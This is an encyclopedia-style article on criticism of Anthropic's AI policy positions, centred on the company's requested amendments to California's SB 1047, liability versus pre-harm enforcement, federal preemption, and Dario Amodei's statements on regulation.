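# Criticism of Anthropic's Policy Positions from Within the AI Safety Community

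## Anthropic, the AI safety community and the kinds of rule in dispute

Anthropic is an American company that builds the Claude family of AI models. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021, citing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason. Since 2024, many people who share that worry have accused the company of lobbying to weaken laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable and costly models, or of failing to back stronger laws. The dispute began over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, and was still going in early December 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply to his critics.

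### The founding of Anthropic and its early supporters

The founders had built some of the technology they worried about. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of them developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that AI models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. They came to think that AI might match people at most intellectual work within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make such a system behave reliably.

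Anthropic justified building frontier models by arguing that safety researchers need them for their work. It said that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It admitted that this was a difficult trade-off, since a safety-minded company could end up speeding the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research, and began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The company also said it would publish conditions for training more capable models, and did so later in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary plan that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models.

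The AI safety community consists of the researchers, forum writers, funders and advocacy groups who work mainly on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. They debate especially on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Many are also involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Members of the community have never agreed about Anthropic. Some think no company should be building advanced AI, while others work at Anthropic.

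Still, many supported the company from the start, partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive regardless and wanted careful people among its builders. Anthropic hired safety researchers, published much of their work, and gave them access to models that a university or charity could not afford to train. Careers advisers pointed engineers towards it, and some wealthy members of the community invested. Supporters also hoped it would help with policy, because lawmakers can dismiss a charity that warns about AI as uninformed or alarmist, but it is harder to dismiss a company that gives the same warning about its own product.

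### The race to the top as an argument

Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", and Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists igniting one among the company's values. Behind it is a view about where the danger comes from. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the risk depends on who builds the systems and how societies govern them. Ordinary competition tempts companies to cut corners. If a careful company does well, the theory goes, its rivals will have to compete on safety too. Applied to law, the argument has three premises:

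1. A company at the frontier has influence over rivals and lawmakers that outsiders lack.
2. Anthropic will use that influence to obtain strong rules.
3. The gain from those rules, and from better practice across the industry, outweighs the harm of adding another strong competitor.

If all three hold, the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier than without it.

Few critics dispute that being at the frontier brings influence. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly hostile essay, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It is less clear how close to the frontier the company has to be. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a page about its governance, says the race to the top depends on technical and commercial viability, a fairly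 modest condition. Amodei went further in October 2026. In a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he called the forces behind the strategy "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, paraphrased this as saying that the strategy *only* works there. Under Amodei's weaker claim, Anthropic could give up some speed and still keep some of its influence.

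Whether the gain outweighs the added competition is much harder to judge, since nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Amodei's evidence includes the company's Mythos-class models. By his account, Anthropic had them in February 2026 and did not release them generally until June, giving up much of a lead of several months. Calvin's evidence on the other side includes $500 billion of computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a summary of an older charge, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. Someone who backed the company on that understanding would have expected it to add much less to the competition than it has.

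Criticism of Anthropic's lobbying targets premise 2, the claim that the company will use its influence to obtain strong rules. A critic can accept that being at the frontier brings influence, take no position on competition, and still object. If Anthropic uses its influence against strong rules, that influence adds to the harm of racing instead of offsetting it, and the added harm grows as the company grows. If Anthropic pushes for weak rules, its influence still brings some benefit, but less to weigh against the extra competition.

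Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the AI companies who posts as So8res, sets a very high bar for how hard the company would have to push for change. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than the competition. He is sure that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything in their power to change the circumstances. Support for modest laws would not meet that standard. Amodei asks readers to weigh the company's whole record, and says he is proud of it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the dispute closely, thinks a company can be the best of those available and still fall short of what the situation requires.

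### Kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest before harm

The rules in dispute differ mainly in how much they let the state do before anything has gone wrong. Restaurant regulation includes a simple example of each kind.

Under liability after harm, the city does not regulate the restaurant's kitchen, but the restaurant pays if customers fall ill. Similarly, an AI developer pays if its model helps cause a catastrophe. Anthropic called this approach "deterrence" in the SB 1047 debate. Its attraction is that the developer, who knows the system best, chooses the precautions.

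A transparency rule requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but sets no standard for the plans. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, is a rule of this kind for frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, gives the usual deadline for reporting an incident as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The state can punish a developer that publishes nothing, but it has much less basis for punishing one that publishes a poor plan and follows it.

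In a mandatory audit, an independent evaluator tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices. CSIS found that legislators in California and New York put an audit requirement into their bills in 2025 and then removed it, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026.

Pre-harm enforcement would let a state attorney general sue an AI developer over careless testing before any disaster had happened, just as a city can fine or close a filthy kitchen before anyone falls ill. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about this power.

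Under licensing, the restaurant cannot open until the city approves it. Similarly, a frontier developer would need permission to train or release a model. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. In practice, licensing differs from pre-harm enforcement because the developer must show that its precautions are adequate before it can proceed, rather than the state having to show that they are inadequate before it can stop the developer.

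Safety advocates have a particular reason to distrust liability as the main tool, because a developer cannot lose more than its assets, however large the damage. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in 10,000. The precaution is worth $100 million to society, so the developer should take it. But it is worth only $10 million to a developer with $100 billion in assets, which will skip it if it considers only money. A catastrophe could also be so bad that no court is left to award damages.

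Actual bills mix these kinds of rule, and a label can be misleading. For example, an audit requirement does little more than a transparency rule if no official has the power to act on the audit report.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules. Many states, for example, have a minimum wage above the federal one. Congress can also set a ceiling, which stops states from going further. States cannot, for example, set their own fuel economy standards for cars, even stricter ones.

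A federal AI law that only requires developers to publish safety plans could be a floor or a ceiling, with the same text on safety plans in either case. As a floor, it would leave the Illinois audit duty in place and give people in states with no AI law some protection. As a ceiling, it would abolish the Illinois duty and stop other states from copying it. Congress can also preempt only part of a subject, so much of a bill's effect depends on how it defines the subject it preempts.

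Judging a federal bill therefore means weighing its safety provisions against the state laws it would remove and those that states might have passed later. Mowshowitz did this with the federal draft that leaked from Anthropic in October 2026, and concluded that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Preemption has been debated throughout the Trump administration. According to CSIS, the White House recommended a light national framework in March 2026 that would preempt both existing and future state AI laws.

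### Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023

Critics often measure Anthropic's later positions against what Amodei told a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) warned of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing expertise for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers put safeguards in place. He said this merited "an urgent policy response" and recommended securing the supply chain of chips and models, setting up a "testing and auditing regime", and funding research on how to measure what AI systems can do.

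Critics remember the testing regime that Amodei proposed to the senators. He compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, useful machines that can kill people if badly designed. He said new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release. Anthropic and six other companies had just made voluntary commitments to the White House that included such testing. Amodei said legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and requiring models to meet set standards before deployment. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially, and that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

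That is a mandatory audit with a pass mark. Since every model would have to pass before release, it would work much like a licence for each model, and it is much stricter than a transparency requirement. But Amodei did not mention penalties, liability or state law, and he said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as overseer, which is a measurement agency and does not police companies. The testimony is therefore good evidence of the kind of rule Anthropic wanted in 2023, but much weaker evidence of what it should have thought about a particular bill.

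In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei writes that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and that early laws might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore settled on transparency and supported transparency laws in 2025. He writes that the risks are now plain and that AI should be regulated like aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's release.

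This account fits awkwardly with Amodei's testimony in July 2023, when he asked for binding tests in the middle of the period he now describes as too early for them. The charitable reading is that he was describing an eventual goal, and that Anthropic later decided the science was not ready. His request for research money fits that reading, but the word "urgent" fits it less well. Amodei (2026) still relies on the testimony, linking to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as an example of the company's advocacy for "well-considered regulation".

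### Three different charges

Critics of Anthropic's lobbying make three charges that people often run together, though each needs its own evidence.

To show that Anthropic weakened a bill, a critic needs the company's request, the bill's text before and after the change, and some reason to think legislators made the change because of Anthropic rather than another company or the governor. Even then, Anthropic could argue that a weaker bill that passes may do more good than a strong one that fails. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". Nobody can check that claim from the final text of the law.

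Failing to support a bill is easier to establish, because endorsements are public. It is harder to decide what the failure means, since most companies have no obligation to endorse a bill. Anthropic is more open to criticism than most because it has offered its influence over rules as part of the case for its own existence. Timing also matters, since an endorsement that arrives when a bill is already certain to pass requires little sacrifice from the company and changes little.

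The charge of saying different things in public and in private is about honesty and is separate from the merits of the bill, since a company can openly lobby for a weak law without deceiving anyone. Proving the charge requires evidence of what was said both publicly and privately, and the private side seldom becomes known, though the leak of October 2026 was an exception. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino called it a translation of ideas that Anthropic had advocated in public for months, and said it left out some of what the company would ultimately like to see in law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains.

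## July 2024: the changes Anthropic asked for in California's SB 1047

Claims about the SB 1047 dispute are easier to check than claims about most of the later ones, because Anthropic put its requests in writing and California publishes every version of its bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors included two advocacy groups from the AI safety community, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice (now Encode AI). The state Senate passed it 32 to 1. On July 23, with the bill in the Assembly, Anthropic sent a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company declined to support the bill as written but promised to support it if legislators made a long list of changes.

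### What the bill required in July 2024

Anthropic was responding to the July 3 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that further trained such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which analysed a slightly earlier version, described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

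The bill was meant to prevent what it called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime.

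Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and managing its risks. The plan had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill did not define reasonable assurance, except to say that it did not require full or practical certainty. Developers could choose their own tests, but they had to name them, state which results would be good enough, and describe the procedure in enough detail for outsiders to repeat it. They also had to be able to shut the model down, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 an outside auditor would check it annually.

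A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the SSPs, certificates and safety incident reports. It would advise the Attorney General on possible violations and publish guidance on preventing critical harms. Developers would have to "consider" this guidance, along with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and similar bodies, but would not have to follow it. From 2027 the Division could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

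The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking any of these rules, whether or not its model had hurt anyone. The fine was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Courts could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused death, injury or harm to property, a theft had occurred, or there was an imminent risk to public safety. If a developer had a bad plan but nothing had yet gone wrong, the state's main remedy was therefore a fine, and only for violations from January 2026 onwards.

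This was a fairly mild form of pre-harm enforcement. The Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous" and denied that the bill created a licensing regime. The denial was correct because no developer needed the state's permission to train or release anything.

### The requests in Anthropic's letter

Anthropic (2024) agreed with much of the case for regulation, writing that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It had applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan much like an SSP, to two product launches and found the burden reasonable. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": frontier developers should have a plan, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

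Anthropic's most important request was to limit enforcement before harm occurred. It wanted the state to be able to sue before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to write, publish or carry out an SSP or made materially false statements about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. Because each developer would decide what its SSP contained, the state could not have sued over a weak plan that the developer followed, and the bill would have worked much like a transparency rule until harm occurred.

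Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what a good plan looked like. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, and the first product launch still exposed many ambiguities in it. The company saw a substantial risk that state agencies would misjudge what prevents catastrophes, and that developers would then spend their effort complying with rules that did not help.

Under Anthropic's proposal, the state would rely on liability after harm instead of suing over bad plans. If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol (SSP) when deciding whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". A developer would share liability if its SSP fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with how courts treat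 laptop manufacturers, who are not blamed when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack because they could not realistically have prevented it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that developers, including itself, have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The July version of the bill already told the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that would help jurors compare a developer's SSP with those of similar developers.

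Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Division. If the state no longer judged the content of SSPs, the Division would have much less to do. The company also objected that the Division's mandate was broad and vague, that it would lack first-hand experience of building frontier models, and that it could harm startups and independent developers if it had a political agenda. Anthropic proposed moving the power to adjust the thresholds to another state agency, which could only raise them.

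The July bill protected whistleblowers who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner with reasonable cause to believe that their employer was breaking the safety rules. It also protected them if they believed a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only reports of false statements about the SSP or failures to follow it, while keeping the existing protections in California's Labor Code. It feared that a broader rule would lead to spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets or disrupted companies over matters barely related to catastrophe. It also wanted to remove the duties on contractors and subcontractors, because these could reach everyone from data labellers to food vendors.

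The bill also gave cloud computing companies duties similar to those banks have under "know your customer" rules. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to check who the customer was and how it was paying, assess whether the customer planned to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. Anthropic asked legislators to delete this section, saying that it duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' own safety practices. It also asked them to delete a rule requiring AI developers and computing providers to publish uniform prices, which it considered unrelated to catastrophic risk.

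The bill gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic asked for 15 days, saying the shorter deadline would distract the people trying to deal with the problem. That is plausible for a confusing malfunction, but the bill also counted the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as an incident, and a thief could do a lot with those in 15 days. California's SB 53 later set a 15-day deadline but added a 24-hour one for imminent danger to life, a compromise Anthropic did not suggest in 2024.

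There were about ten smaller requests. These were the most significant:

- Testing plans would not have to be completely precise or repeatable by outsiders. Anthropic called such plans "wet clay", and said that a developer could not describe every test before a training run lasting several months.
- The bill would drop its references to perjury and criminal penalties.
- Courts could order a developer to lock up a dangerous model under high security, but not to delete every copy. Deletion could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and money to create.
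- The definition of critical harm would exclude US military and intelligence operations, and would lose a catch-all clause for harms of similar severity.

One of Anthropic's proposed changes would have strengthened the bill by requiring every covered developer to publish its SSP, with redactions where appropriate. The July version required developers to send their SSPs to the Division but not to publish them. Anthropic also did not ask legislators to drop the audits due to start in 2028.

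Anthropic promised its support only if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the bill. It argued that a shorter bill would win more allies because much of the opposition was to provisions outside the core safety measures. Wiener revised the bill in August, partly based on Anthropic's input, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). The governor vetoed it in September.

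### The analysis on LessWrong

Reporters obtained the letter within days, and a LessWrong writer then assessed each of its requests. He disagreed with Anthropic on the main point but accepted a surprising amount of the rest.

He was happy to see the pricing rule removed. He suspected it was a favour to the bill's third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, and noted that it seemed to force anyone with a large enough computing cluster to sell access to it. He thought the customer checks could be removed too, as long as the federal rules were real and did not depend on an executive order that the next president could repeal. He accepted that the duties on contractors imposed substantial costs for no obvious benefit. He regarded the perjury clause as standard legal language, and thought Anthropic probably wanted it removed because so many people were panicking about it. He agreed that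 there would be little point in having the Division if the state moved to liability after harm.

His main objection was that the limit on pre-harm enforcement removed the bill's main mechanism for preventing a catastrophe. Under the July version, the Attorney General could take a company to court over a grossly inadequate testing plan. Under Anthropic's version, much would depend on the quality of a company's SSP, but he could not tell who was supposed to judge it. If it was the courts, he doubted they would do better than the Division. Industry would be less likely to capture them, but they would have no experts in the field.

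He was also unconvinced about testing, because a developer that cannot write down a precise testing procedure without a lot of extra work probably cannot carry it out reliably either. He took the worry about whistleblowers leaking secrets seriously, since with enough employees, one will eventually make a wild misjudgement about a model that everyone else thinks is safe. But he found it strange to suggest that a company should be able to stop an employee from warning the Attorney General about an unreasonable risk, and said it would be better to reduce the damage from false alarms. A commenter was much more worried about the opposite mistake, in which a company goes ahead with something dangerous despite its own staff's concerns.

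Anthropic can partly answer this criticism, because the July bill let the Attorney General publish a whistleblower's complaint if that served the public interest. But legislators could have addressed this concern by protecting trade secrets in published complaints, without taking protection away from the employees.

The writer concluded that the letter did not contain the changes one would expect from a company mainly concerned with averting human extinction, though he added that SB 1047 itself was muddled about whether that was its purpose. He was unsure whether the July bill would do more good than harm. He found it "extremely unclear" whether the Attorney General's power would ever be useful, since that might depend heavily on who worked at the Division. If legislators accepted all of Anthropic's changes, he expected the bill to do much less good or harm. He thought the world was in serious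 danger as things stood, so he would probably have gambled on the Division, without much enthusiasm.

That falls well short of saying that Anthropic had ruined a good law. The letter is also hard to explain by profit alone. In another discussion of it, a commenter argued that SB 1047 might have helped Anthropic commercially, because Anthropic was perhaps the frontier developer best placed to comply and the law would have slowed its competitors.

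### How much a developer can lose

Under the LessWrong analysis, a commenter put numbers on the central objection to liability, that a developer cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are *A* and its model causes harm *H*, the largest share of the damage it can bear is

min(*A*, *H*) / *H*

Suppose the developer has $5 billion. If its model causes $1 billion of damage, it can pay for all of it, and the prospect of paying gives it good reason to be careful. If its model contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, it loses its $5 billion, which covers 1.25% of the cost, and everyone else bears the other $395 billion.

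Even that figure is a maximum, because under Anthropic's proposal a court would also have to find that the SSP fell short and that the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. If victims won half of such cases, the developer's expected share would drop to about 0.6%.

For example, a precaution that reduces the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one in 10,000 is worth $40 million to society, but at most $500,000 to a developer with $5 billion. Under the July bill, a developer with a model just over the cost threshold might also face a $10 million fine for skipping the precaution. If it thought the state had a 50% chance of catching it and winning, the fine would add $5 million to its incentive to take the precaution. That is ten times the incentive from liability, but still far short of $40 million. The fine grows with the cost of the training run, however. A billion-dollar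 run would mean a first fine of up to $100 million, which at the same odds would add up to $50 million, enough to close the gap.

Anthropic now has far more than $5 billion to lose. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put its market value at nearly $2.2 trillion on December 3, 2026. On paper, it could pay for the $400 billion catastrophe five times over, so the share of the damage it could cover rises from 1.25% to 100%. The damage would have to reach $176 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year, for that share to fall back to 1.25%.

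But market value is what investors think the company's future profits are worth, and most of it is not money that a court could hand to victims. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), the company's stock market listing and a private share sale raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. The table gives the largest share of the damage that a developer could bear with each amount:

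| What the developer can pay | $1 billion of damage | $400 billion of damage | $10 trillion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (the commenter's example) | 100% | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| $119.5 billion (money raised by Anthropic) | 100% | 30% | 1.2% |
| $2.2 trillion (Anthropic's market value) | 100% | 100% | 22% |

The figure for Anthropic probably lies between the last two rows. Victims might have to compete with other creditors, since the company has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The share price would also collapse if Claude had just helped to cause a disaster, because customers would leave and governments might shut the company down. If the shares lost 90% of their value, the remaining $220 billion would cover 55% of the damage.

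Deterrence arguably depends on what shareholders lose, whether or not the victims receive it. In this example, shareholders would lose almost $2 trillion before any court ruled, with or without the liability that Anthropic proposed. The prospect of that loss should already deter them, and the liability rule adds only the last $220 billion.

So the objection is weaker for today's Anthropic than for the $5 billion developer in the example, at least for disasters that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it still applies to smaller developers, and a law has to work for all the companies it covers. SB 1047 covered anyone who spent $100 million on training a sufficiently large model. That could include a reckless startup with a few billion dollars, which is the kind of developer liability deters least.

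The commenter accepted that liability might work if several $1 billion disasters came well before the first $400 billion one, since developers would then learn caution from losses they could afford. Liability would help little if AI went quickly from harmless to catastrophic. Another commenter suggested making developers buy insurance for a very large sum. Insurers would charge careless developers more, so developers would pay for their risks before any disaster happened. But insurers can go bankrupt too, so this works only for disasters small enough for the insurer to survive. Anthropic did not propose compulsory insurance in its letter.

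If an AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to award damages, so a company worth $2.2 trillion would pay no more than one worth $5 billion. The people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But they have that reason without any law, and each of them has only one life to lose, while the risk falls on eight billion people. Anthropic itself had written that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

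Anthropic's best answer to the extinction problem was its exception for imminent catastrophic risk, which would still have let the state act before any harm. But the state could have used that power only if it learned of the danger in time, and several of Anthropic's other requests would have made this harder. There would have been no specialist office to read the SSPs. Employees who told the Attorney General they thought a model was dangerous would have lost the bill's protection unless the company had also broken or lied about its SSP. The state might not have heard about an incident for 15 days. Published SSPs would have helped, but a plan written before training may contain nothing about problems that arose later. Most of these requests are defensible individually, but together they would have left California with little chance of learning about an imminent catastrophe soon enough to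 stop it.

### Whether anyone knew the right rules in 2024

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, compared Anthropic's proposal to banning the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. The comparison shows what Anthropic was asking the state to give up, but the best reply is that in July 2024 nobody could test an AI model's safety as reliably as regulators could test a drug's. Anthropic's RSP, the first policy of its kind in the industry, was less than a year old. Anthropic warned of "locking the industry in" to poor practices. If California had settled on the wrong tests, developers might have spent years passing them while the real dangers went unexamined.

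The worry was reasonable, but the July bill was less rigid than the letter implied. It set reasonable assurance as the goal and let each developer choose its own tests. Developers had to review their SSPs every year and could change them. The Division had to review its guidance every two years, so the guidance could change too, though slowly for AI. The danger of fixing the wrong rules in place came mainly from this guidance, because a cautious company would probably have treated it as binding to avoid looking bad in court for ignoring official advice.

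It is also unclear how much harm bad guidance would have done. One commenter pointed out that a developer could follow useless guidance and still take every precaution it would have taken anyway, losing only the time and attention spent on the guidance. The commenter guessed that the Division would be worth having even if the chance of good guidance was only 20% to 40%, but admitted that this was not based on a proper calculation. This seems right if the wasted effort is small. It is less convincing if a developer has only a handful of people who understand catastrophic risk and they would have to do the paperwork.

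A deeper problem is that Anthropic's alternative required the same knowledge. After a catastrophe, a court would have to decide whether the developer's SSP had fallen short of best practice. Knowing what had gone wrong would help, but the court would have to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care beforehand, when, by Anthropic's account, nobody knew what reasonable care involved. A developer with good lawyers could defend almost any plan on those grounds, so the less was known about best practice, the weaker the deterrent would be.

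An official also doesn't need settled science to recognise a terrible plan. If a developer's SSP contained no test for help with biological weapons, for example, the Attorney General could see the problem without knowing the best such test. A rule that allowed fines only for grossly inadequate plans would have dealt with much of Anthropic's concern and kept some of the bill's power to prevent harm. Anthropic did not propose such a rule. It wrote that pre-harm enforcement might make sense "in a more mature industry", but suggested no date or condition for introducing it.

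Another commenter argued in 2024 that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, governments had to start building their agencies immediately, because that would take just as long. Anthropic's own letter cited Amodei's Senate testimony that the danger was close. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that powerful AI would keep advancing without consensus in Washington. By June 2026, five months after SB 1047's fines would have begun, Amodei was calling for mandatory outside testing and government power to block a model's release. Nobody could have known in July 2024 that the dates would fall so close together. But the bill already delayed its fines until 2026, and a Division that started work in 2025 would have had up to a year to learn before the first one.

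## August 2024: the amended SB 1047 and the dispute over Anthropic's part in it

In mid-August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with a long list of amendments, many of which matched requests in Anthropic's July letter. The full Assembly approved the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Anthropic had promised its support only if legislators made all of its changes, and they made about half. The company responded with a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, and its critics still dispute whether that letter counts as support.

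### The amendments

The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Result | The final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly adopted | Most fines require actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety, but court orders do not |
| Judge developers partly by the quality of their SSPs | Adopted | The SSP's quality is "relevant but not conclusive" to whether a developer took reasonable care |
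| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Mostly adopted | An existing state agency, with a new nine-member board, takes over some of its powers |
| Make developers publish their SSPs | Adopted | Developers must publish redacted copies |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Adopted | No pricing rule |
| Drop perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted | No criminal penalties |
| Stop courts from ordering a model's deletion | Partly adopted | No mention of deletion, but courts can grant any relief they think appropriate |
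| Relax the rules on describing tests | Mostly refused | Developers must still record tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Refused | Employees can still report an unreasonable risk when their employer has broken no law |
| Remove duties on contractors | Refused | Contractors still cannot silence or punish whistleblowers |
| Drop the customer checks by cloud companies | Refused | The checks remain |
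| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused | The deadline remains 72 hours |
| Narrow the definition of critical harm | Refused | The catch-all clause remains, with no exclusion for military operations |

Anthropic described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own version and the original, which is fair as a count of the requests that were met. But the requests were not equally important, and Anthropic got most of what it wanted on the biggest one, which concerned enforcement before harm.

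Under the July version, the Attorney General could seek a fine for any violation, but a court could stop a model only after harm or when danger was imminent. In the final bill, legislators let courts order a developer to obey any part of the law at any time, but limited most fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, lists the exceptions as violations by auditors and cloud companies and retaliation against whistleblowers, with fines of around $50,000 each.

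If a developer's SSP contained no test for help with biological weapons, the July version of the bill would have let the state fine the developer up to 10% of its training costs. The final bill would instead have let the state ask a court to make the developer write a proper plan. That is in some ways a stronger power, because a rich company can pay a fine and carry on. But it is a weaker deterrent, since a developer that lost in court would only have to take the precaution it should have taken anyway, and so might as well wait to see whether the state noticed. Under the final bill, even a developer with no SSP would have faced no fine until that failure caused harm or an imminent risk.

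The amended bill had stricter audit requirements. Developers would have needed an annual outside audit starting in 2026, two years earlier than in the July version, and would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state agency would also have been able to set binding rules for auditors.

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the changes. Senator Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". So the claim that Anthropic helped weaken SB 1047's penalties is true. Whether that was bad depends on what the changes achieved, and they did not win over the bill's opponents in Congress. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats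 (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill.

### The letter of August 21

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". It expected companies like itself to be able to comply. In its view, the main benefit was that every covered developer would have to have an SSP and be honest about it. Some developers still had no such plan, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Anthropic also liked the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its SSP, which it thought would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk.

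Anthropic's concerns were mostly about the enforcement powers that remained. Because auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the loosely worded duty to take reasonable care, it worried that officials might use the audit rules to bring back the kind of prescriptive guidance it had objected to in July. It called the power to seek court orders before any harm occurred "a vector for overreach". It also listed its rejected requests on customer checks, incident reports and whistleblowers, but thought the burdens would probably be manageable if officials used good judgement.

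Unlike the July letter, the August letter included a rough date for stricter rules. Anthropic wrote that a prescriptive framework could make sense in perhaps as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block releases 22 months later, roughly on that schedule. This makes it harder to dismiss the company's references to a "more mature industry" as a way of putting off regulation forever.

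In the same letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse of AI was perhaps one to three years away, so the danger could arrive before the rules. One reader in the AI safety community found it hard to reconcile this forecast with Anthropic's opposition to pre-harm enforcement and to a specialist state office. Another replied that the two could be consistent, because a small Californian office might add little if only a few large companies would have dangerous models and could contain them, or if only federal agencies could deal with the threat. Anthropic suggested that catastrophic risks might in theory be best handled federally, but it doubted that Congress would act in time.

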